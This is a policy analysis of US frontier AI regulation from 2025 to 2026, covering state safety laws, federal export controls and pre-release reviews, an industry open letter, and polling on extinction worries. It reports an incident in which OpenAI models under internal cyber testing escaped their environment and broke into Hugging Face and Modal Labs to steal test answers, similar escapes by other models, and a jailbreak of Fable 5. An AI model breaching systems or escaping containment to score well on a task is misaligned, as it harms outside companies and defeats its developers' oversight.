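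Newsom then asked a group of experts what to do instead. Senator Scott Wiener drew on their "trust, but verify" approach for his next bill, SB 53, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The bill required companies to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. Wiener had to weaken it after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Newsom signed it in September 2025.

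In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law before signing it that December. She signed the final text in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

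| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Bars unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
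| Status in early December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Replaced | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Most duties under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, sets them out. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it:

- decides which abilities would make a model capable of catastrophe
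- reduces the risk and checks its safeguards before release
- uses outside assessors
- guards unreleased model weights
- manages danger from models it uses only internally.

Both laws define catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime with little human involvement, or escaped its developer's control. A developer that discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury must tell the authorities within 24 hours. California's law also protects employees who report such dangers, but New York's does not.

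California requires large developers to send its emergency services office a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. This gives the state some information about the models companies may be using to build newer ones, which a law covering only public releases would miss. But neither law requires companies to run particular tests or get permission to train a model, and Biden's order didn't either.

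The penalties are small for companies this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train could have brought a $100 million penalty. The new laws therefore depend less on fines than on publicity, employees who speak up and companies' wish to avoid being caught breaking their published promises.

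Both states are still setting up enforcement. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, when Hochul said the state might also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general set up an enforcement unit in November, and large developers have until 1 January to register (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). California's technology department can recommend new definitions for the state's law before 1 January.

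Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026. The accounting firm KPMG suggests in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) that such laws could become a national standard in practice if states keep adopting similar rules. The free-market American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues value SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy and say that California still needs to address automated AI research.

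States have therefore replaced much of what Washington repealed in January 2025, and some of what they require is public, unlike the reports under Biden's order. They have not replaced the power to stop a release, which neither governor would sign into law. Both governors were Democrats dealing with Democratic legislatures, so opposition from the Trump administration was not the only obstacle. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) describes a new proposal to limit the computing resources that organisations can use, which may test in 2027 whether a state can slow development.

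### The attempts to stop the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium in the Senate so that states would risk losing broadband money if they regulated AI. Supporters argued that companies could not comply with 50 sets of rules and still stay ahead of China.

Cruz then negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children online and to protect musicians from AI imitations. She withdrew from the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. The 99 included supporters of the moratorium, such as Cruz, who joined the majority once they had clearly lost. Many opponents were defending laws on child safety, deepfakes and consumer protection, or states' right to make their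 own laws, and few were thinking about AI catastrophe.

Republican leaders tried again in the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. "You have to have a central source of approval when they need approval," he said in the Oval Office, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. In the order, he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the most onerous ones and set conditions on broadband grants.

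An executive order cannot cancel a state law. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, advised that state AI laws would stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acted. It also noted that Trump had exempted child safety rules from his proposals for overriding states. According to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, the only state law Trump named was Colorado's, which concerns discrimination by algorithms. Baker Botts thought SB 53 and the RAISE Act could be affected too.

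The order did not deter state lawmakers. By June 2026 they had introduced more AI bills than in all of 2025, according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). KPMG considered it still unclear whether the administration would challenge the California, New York or Illinois laws. Congress remains the more serious threat to these laws, since it can override them by statute.

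### Whether a more alert government would be safer

People who want AI slowed disagree about whether it would help if officials grasped how powerful AI might become. Many assume it would, but some argue that a government that only partly understands the danger could be worse than one that doesn't understand it at all.

Their reasoning depends on securitisation, the idea that a leader can justify exceptional measures only if the audience accepts that survival is at stake. The measures that follow depend on what the leader names as the threat. Slowing AI development looks like surrender if the threat is China, but like self-defence if it is an AI system that nobody can control.

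On this account, a slowdown could come about by three routes:

- **General public worry.** People fear for their jobs, their children or their privacy, and politicians respond with rules that burden AI companies. Few voters need to believe in extinction. But such rules might restrict the products companies sell and leave them free to keep improving models internally.
- **Fear of extinction.** An accident, a convincing demonstration or the president's own judgement persuades the government that AI itself might kill or disempower everyone. An accident would help only if people blamed the AI. If they blamed terrorists or China, they might want more powerful AI for defence.
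- **National security.** Officials conclude that a race to superintelligence would endanger the United States even if it won, since the winner might lose control of the system or provoke an attack, and they negotiate limits with China.

Public worry and fear of extinction can both influence policy while security officials are not treating AI as a struggle for survival. Once they do, they are likely to override domestic concerns, as they overrode civil liberties after the attacks of September 2001. The government then races because it believes AI could give one country a decisive advantage over all others but does not yet believe the winner would be in danger too. Proponents call this stage the "valley of doom". A government that came to understand the whole danger would stop racing and seek an agreement.

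To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 60% if the government stays unaware, 40% if it becomes partly aware and 80% if it becomes fully aware. If an alerted government has probability q of becoming fully aware and otherwise becomes partly aware, alerting it gives a chance of 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q). That exceeds 0.6 only if q is above one half. If the chance under partial awareness were 55% instead of 40%, q would only have to exceed one fifth.

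The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan, proposed when American leaders feared a nuclear arms race but also wanted to keep their monopoly. A more recent example is the top recommendation of a congressional commission on China in November 2024, which was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence.

A related forecast from 2024, "soft nationalisation", is that an alarmed government would take control of AI companies step by step. Its proponents doubt that Washington would seize the companies, because the firms are worth too much, their AI work is too entangled with their other business, and officials believe that competition drives innovation. They expect the government to add controls as its security concerns grow, starting with contracts and reporting, then resident inspectors, limits on customers, licences for training and perhaps seats on company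 boards. They think the government would avoid measures that slowed American research unless China agreed to similar limits.

### Replies to the argument

If AI keeps improving, officials will notice its military uses whether or not anyone warns them about extinction. The advice to leave the government unaware therefore fails, because officials would still learn about AI from generals and companies, and would hear little about losing control. People who worry about the valley mostly accept this. They recommend separating the ordinary technology race from a race to superintelligence, and preparing ways to verify an agreement so that restraint looks less risky.

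Security officials can also favour restraint. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, partly because such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and other countries might copy them. In 1972 the superpowers limited missile defences. As chair of the NSCAI, Eric Schmidt had urged the country to embrace the AI competition. But in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its projects. The three expected the threat of sabotage to discourage a reckless race.

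Such deterrence works only if rivals can find the project and damage it. A government that believed its data centres were safe underground, or feared that China had hidden some, might conclude that it should go faster. The national security case for slowing down is therefore less dependable than fear of extinction, which is a reason to stop no matter who is ahead.

A more basic problem is that "awareness" combines several beliefs that officials can hold separately: that very powerful AI is possible, that it is coming soon, that it would give its owner dominance, and that its owner might lose control of it. Unless someone measures each belief, the theory is almost impossible to refute, because its proponents could call any government that races partly aware and any that stops fully aware.

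The events of 2025 support the claim that talk of a race weakens interest in safety. Vance and the plan both cited competition as a reason to reject regulation, and supporters of the moratorium in Congress cited it to argue against state laws. But the administration also opposed regulation in many other industries and had close ties to technology investors, so it might have made the same choices without competition from China.

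The claim that Washington entered the valley that year is harder to defend. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds. A government that saw AI as a struggle for national survival would probably have kept its best chips from its rival. Congress also did not fund the proposed race to general intelligence. Officials mostly treated AI as an industry in which they wanted American companies to win.

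The forecast of soft nationalisation was also only partly right in 2025. The Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Contracts and shareholdings are among the tools the forecast describes, but officials did not use them that year to control how anyone trained a frontier model.

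The approach that relied on general worry about AI had the clearest success, because a coalition concerned mainly with children, artists and states' rights defeated the moratorium on state AI laws. This allowed state laws on frontier AI to remain, although the coalition did not have catastrophe in mind. Those laws did not slow anyone's research.

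## January to August 2026: Washington begins to restrict frontier models

In the first half of 2026 the Trump administration used federal power against Anthropic twice, for opposite reasons. Early in the year it blacklisted the company for limiting what the military could do with its models. In June it forced the company to withdraw two models that officials thought were too easy to misuse. The administration still disliked regulation and presented nearly everything else it did about frontier models that summer as voluntary.

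### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon wanted a new contract that would let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and the control of autonomous weapons. After an ultimatum in February failed to settle the dispute, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). The label, which no American business had received before, barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models at all and contractors from using them on Pentagon work.

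Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different laws, in court and got opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other 2–1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

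The majority's reasoning could matter well beyond this contract. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a model after release needs to be able to change, restrict or switch off the model. If officials can treat that ability as a danger in itself, a company that sells to the military has a reason to give it up.

A reasonable argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. But the Pentagon could have acted on that argument by buying from another company. Instead, it chose a penalty that also affected Anthropic's business with defence contractors. Anthropic had not designed its two limits to prevent a catastrophe, but the government could use the same penalty against a company that had.

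### Mythos and the order of 2 June

On 7 April Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and combine them into working attacks. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic decided against a general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more software companies, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

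Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response to Mythos, largely because hackers might use such a model to attack the financial system, which officials already had a duty to protect. On 17 April he and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the discussion, and one official said that every department except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models (Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026)).

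Later that month, the White House first tried to restrict access to a frontier model by telling Anthropic it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations. It cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The White House later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas.

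By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), so an understanding with Anthropic alone would no longer have been enough. The Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House also drafted an executive order on reviewing models before release and invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing on 21 May.

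The White House called off the ceremony about three hbefore it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March and still advised him informally, had phoned the president that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump. Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quoted a source who said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers" wanted.

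On the other side, Bessent's faction wanted the president to sign the order, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's political movement had just urged him to make testing mandatory, as Frazier and Rozenshtein describe in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). The two law professors thought the draft order was about as mild as a serious response could be. They warned on 26 May that without a settled process, the White House would improvise in an emergency and probably overreach.

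Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry had wanted to cut this to 14. The final version allowed up to 30 days and added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies had to consult, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the main technical decision, which is whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" based on a classified test of its cyber capabilities. A developer may then offer the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners, whom the company and officials choose together. One clause rules out using these provisions to require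 a licence for developing or releasing a model.

Trump's definition is narrower than President Biden's because it covers only cyber capabilities. It excludes a model that is poor at hacking but could evade human control or help design a pathogen.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but had much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of these safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models.

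At 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign nationals could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. PBS reported that the president had agreed with the concerns about Fable 5 before his team imposed the restrictions.

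Lutnick used the same kind of letter his department had sent Nvidia in 2022. He cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

A bigger legal doubt is whether using a model online counts as exporting it. Fable 5's users receive its answers but not its weights or code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the rules for foreigners inside the United States exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original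 code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

The technical case against Fable 5 also looks weak. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 security executives and experts supported its position in an open letter (iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

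Officials may also have been motivated by concern about Chinese access. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the approved list of 111, including a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source told Albergotti (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026) that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak, so if Chinese access was the main concern, Anthropic spent the first days responding to a different one.

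Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had influenced the decision and said that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that no company could make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

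The dispute ended with an agreement. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks promptly, and to provide staff and compute for testing. On 26 June officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported. He was not using the word in its technical sense, which is whether an AI system has the aims its developers intended.

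In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not have to. He added that companies that ignored the voluntary process now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies, and a Texas Republican asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement (S&P Global (2026)).

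### GPT-5.6 and the August review

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was nearly ready when the administration acted against Anthropic. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to give the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had judged the most capable version, Sol, to be below the "critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety policy.

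Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and reportedly warned him against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval (Tom's Hardware). OpenAI agreed to a limited preview but said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems (OpenAI). After CAISI did more testing, OpenAI released all three versions to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began.

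When news outlets reported that the government had cleared the launch, a White House official objected. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decided when to release their models. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order, because it had just seen a competitor lose its best product in an afternoon.

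Officials established the permanent review process on 4 August, when they met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. The companies agreed to a voluntary framework, which the administration did not plan to publish, according to Forlini (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know what made a model powerful enough to qualify, or which "trusted partners" would get early access to it.

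One of the few details to emerge, reported in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, is that the framework excludes open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall. There is a case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. It is harder to see why the government would need to hide who takes part or how a company can challenge a decision.

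| Step | When | Legal basis | Stated worry | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to wider Mythos access | Late April | None announced | Security, scarce computing power | Some weeks, then partial approval |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12–30 June | Export control letter | Cyberattack, foreign military intelligence | 18 days |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | Late June to 9 July | Informal request | Cyberattack | About two weeks |
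| Review before release | From 4 August | Order of 2 June, voluntary | Cyberattack | Up to 30 days before partners get a model |

In none of these cases did officials publicly give loss of control as the reason.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. During an internal test of their cybersecurity skills, the models had left a closed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. They also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before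 OpenAI had connected it with its own testing.

This was a real but limited loss of control. The models committed a serious breach, without OpenAI's authorisation, to score well on a task it had given them. Outsiders noticed the breach first. The incident is good evidence that a capable model may break rules to reach a goal, but weaker evidence that it would seek power for its own sake or resist being shut down. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

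The incident also exposed a gap in the government's approach. CAISI had tested Sol before its public launch, mainly to stop outsiders from misusing it. But the break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, and the company had never intended to release the prototype. A review triggered by a planned release would probably never have covered it.

Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had made OpenAI pause its own model training. He told reporters he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development. Several outside experts thought the breach might have been serious enough to trigger the pause in development that OpenAI promises in its safety policy, though the company did not confirm this. In early August, OpenAI promised a slower rollout for its next model. Reports also emerged that week that a Meta model and the Chinese model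 Kimi K3 had escaped their test environments.

The effect on the public and government was smaller, at least at first. Coleman suggests that the public reacted mildly because the details came out over several weeks. The framework the White House presented two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure was still voluntary, and officials had designed it around release.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

The incident's clearest political effect was inside the industry. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists 1,134 initial signatories.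 Of these, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By early August there were 1,324 signatories (Willison (2026)).

The employees' one request was that Washington back international work on the technical tools and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They reasoned that companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition kept any one of them from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow them all down.

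OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, when it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down or Congress to pass a law. They also did not say what should trigger a slowdown, who would order it or how long it should last. Some wanted much more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later.

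Most objections at the time were to slowing down, which the letter did not ask for. One was that China would catch up. Another was the cost, since by Axios' figures about 40% of the stock market's value depended on expectations about AI. These are much weaker objections to developing the tools. Research on how to verify activity in a data centre would cost little and would not delay any American company. Without verification, a slowdown would depend on trusting competitors and China.

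Forecasts of AI progress are also a good argument for starting early. The earliest of the AI Futures Project's median estimates for AI that can fully automate coding is 2027. If the tools took two years to build, work that started in mid-2026 would finish in mid-2028, which may be too late.

People who want an immediate slowdown have a better objection. Endorsing preparation commits companies to almost nothing, so they can keep racing while others prepare, and politicians can support research on pacing instead of deciding whether to pace. The letter contains no commitment that would show whether the companies meant to use the tools. It might have been stronger if their leaders had promised to accept inspectors as soon as competitors did. But Wildeford's account suggests that many signatories might have refused to support a pause, and the number of senior signatories was much of what made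 the letter newsworthy.

The letter also does not settle what to do about open-weight models. Auditors could inspect a few large companies, but not everyone who builds on a published model. In the same weeks, many people in the industry backed a separate open letter defending open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign it and instead published its own position, warning that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States and that others might use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

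### What the restrictions delayed

The government's restrictions delayed releases but probably had very little effect on development, since companies could keep training their next models. The restrictions may even have freed some compute for training, because serving a model takes fewer chips when the public cannot use it. The AI Futures Project's simplest design for a pause would do the opposite, requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

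The export controls could have slowed research because they also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, many of whom relied on the company's models for their work. But those employees could still use its older models, and the controls lasted only 18 days. The only reported halt in training was the one OpenAI imposed on itself after the Hugging Face break-in.

Most of the conditions drawn from earlier dangers were present when Washington imposed the restrictions. Officials heard about Mythos from sources they already listened to, including bank regulators' own department, the NSA and the head of Amazon. These sources described an ordinary security threat, which was easier to accept than a theory about extinction. Mythos also visibly demonstrated the threat before any disaster had occurred. The government already had tools to respond, since CAISI was testing models and the Commerce Department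 was sending export control letters.

The June order's low cost helps to explain why Trump signed it, after his staff had cut the review period by two thirds. Low cost does not explain the controls on Fable 5, which were very expensive for a company worth nearly a trillion dollars. Officials may have imposed them anyway because the cost fell on a single company with few allies in the administration. They treated OpenAI more gently two weeks later, though OpenAI had cooperated from the start.

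The condition about rivals had the most influence on the kind of restriction Washington chose. In 2025 officials had cited competition with China as a reason to leave companies alone. In 2026 it became a reason to intervene, because the United States might lose its lead if China could use or copy its models. Security officials therefore had a reason to control who could use Mythos, but not to slow work on its successor.

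## American opinion from 2018 to August 2026

Nearly every restriction that Washington placed on frontier AI in the summer of 2026 was a response to hacking. The public had broader worries. Most Americans expected AI to destroy jobs and wanted more regulation, and a little under half said they were concerned that it would end the human race. People who want AI slowed often quote that last figure, and several polls support it, but Americans give very different answers when pollsters change the question.

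### A survey before ChatGPT

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out, YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI for researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, found that few respondents had strong views. After reading a short explanation of AI, 41% supported developing it and 22% opposed it. The rest took neither side or did not know.

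Each respondent began the questionnaire by rating five dangers picked at random from a list of 15, all of which could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. They judged how likely each was to happen within ten years and how severe the effects would be. Respondents considered harm from AI less likely and less severe than most of the other dangers, and rated it close to harm from synthetic biology. They thought natural disasters, cyberattacks and extreme weather were the most likely, and weapons of mass destruction the most severe.

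The order of these dangers is more informative than the probabilities. Taken literally, the average answers imply that about eight of the 15 would happen by 2028. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that many people simply chose answers near the middle of the scale.

AI's low position might mean that people saw little danger in it, or that they expected the danger to come after the ten years were up. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When asked about machines able to do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person, 12% of respondents expected the outcome to be "extremely bad", possibly human extinction, and about another fifth expected it to be bad on balance. But the median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, so many people who feared them should not have thought the danger was far off.

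Only 26% of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 41% for technology companies as a group. Half trusted university researchers to develop AI, and 49% trusted the military. The low confidence in the federal government is awkward for anyone who wants it to control the pace of AI, though people can want AI regulated even if they have little confidence in the current regulator.

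Zhang and Dafoe also described to respondents an AI arms race between the United States and China. They asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and the two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Some respondents first read a passage in which Stephen Hawking urged people to use AI for everyone's good instead of destroying civilisation, but this made no detectable difference to their answers.

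### One question, seven readings

The longest series of comparable polls on AI and extinction began in April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov has repeated the question several times since.

| When YouGov asked | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
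|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | Margin of about 4 points | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

Critics complained that the first poll had led people towards a worried answer. Its question about extinction came after one about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and another, about a pause, that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". A few days later YouGov ran a second poll that met most of these objections. It dropped the intelligence question and put the pause question after the extinction one. It also listed AI alongside eight other threats and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did.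 The total was again 46%.

The share of Americans who feared extinction from AI then fell to 43% in YouGov's poll of November 2023 and to 36% a year later, according to Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* It was back at 43% by June 2025 (YouGov 2025) and reached 45% in YouGov's *AI* (2026). This was almost exactly the same share as three years earlier, although AI had improved enormously in that time.

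The sample changed from all adults to adult citizens, but this can hardly explain the pattern. Non-citizens make up about 8% of American adults. Even if they were 20 points more worried than citizens, leaving them out would lower the total by less than 2 points. The two polls in April 2023, one of all adults and one of adult citizens, also agreed.

Chance is a more serious concern. For example, the polls that showed a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June each had a margin of error of about 4 points. That margin is 1.96 standard errors, so each poll's standard error is 4 ÷ 1.96, or about 2.04 points. The standard error of the difference between two separate polls is √(2.04² + 2.04²), or about 2.9 points. The 6-point rise is therefore about 2.1 standard errors, just above 1.96, the threshold for the usual test of statistical significance.

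Rounding alone could reverse that conclusion. Results of 37.4% and 42.6% would also appear as 37% and 43%, but the rise would be 5.2 points, too small to pass the test. The test also assumes that someone chose the comparison in advance. Anyone who searches a series for the most striking change is more likely to find one that chance produced.

The larger changes are much less likely to be sampling error. The fall from 46% in the second poll of April 2023 to 36% in late 2024 is nearly four standard errors, and the rise to 45% in 2026 is more than three. Americans on YouGov's panel did become less worried and then more worried again. The panel is opt-in, so the true national level of worry could be several points higher or lower throughout.

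A pollster can detect smaller changes by polling the same people again, because whatever is unusual about the sample is then mostly the same both times. If people's answers in the two polls had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the example would fall from 2.9 points to about 2.0. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reinterviewed 1,241 adults in June and July 2026 for an AI survey they had taken part in that February and March. YouGov instead draws a new sample from its panel each time.

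Between November 2023 and 2026, the share of people who said they were not very or not at all concerned about extinction fell from 47% to 38%, and the share who were unsure rose from 11% to 18%. Concern rose by only 2 points. The longer questionnaire in 2026 may account for some of this. YouGov asked about extinction last of the 30 questions it published, after others on weapons, surveillance and conscious machines.

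It is not clear why concern fell and then recovered. The first polls were taken at the height of publicity about the pause letter, and no disaster followed, so the decline looks like the second half of Downs's attention cycle. The recovery has no obvious trigger. Anthropic's Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in cannot explain it, because Anthropic revealed Mythos five days after the 2026 poll closed and the break-in happened that July.

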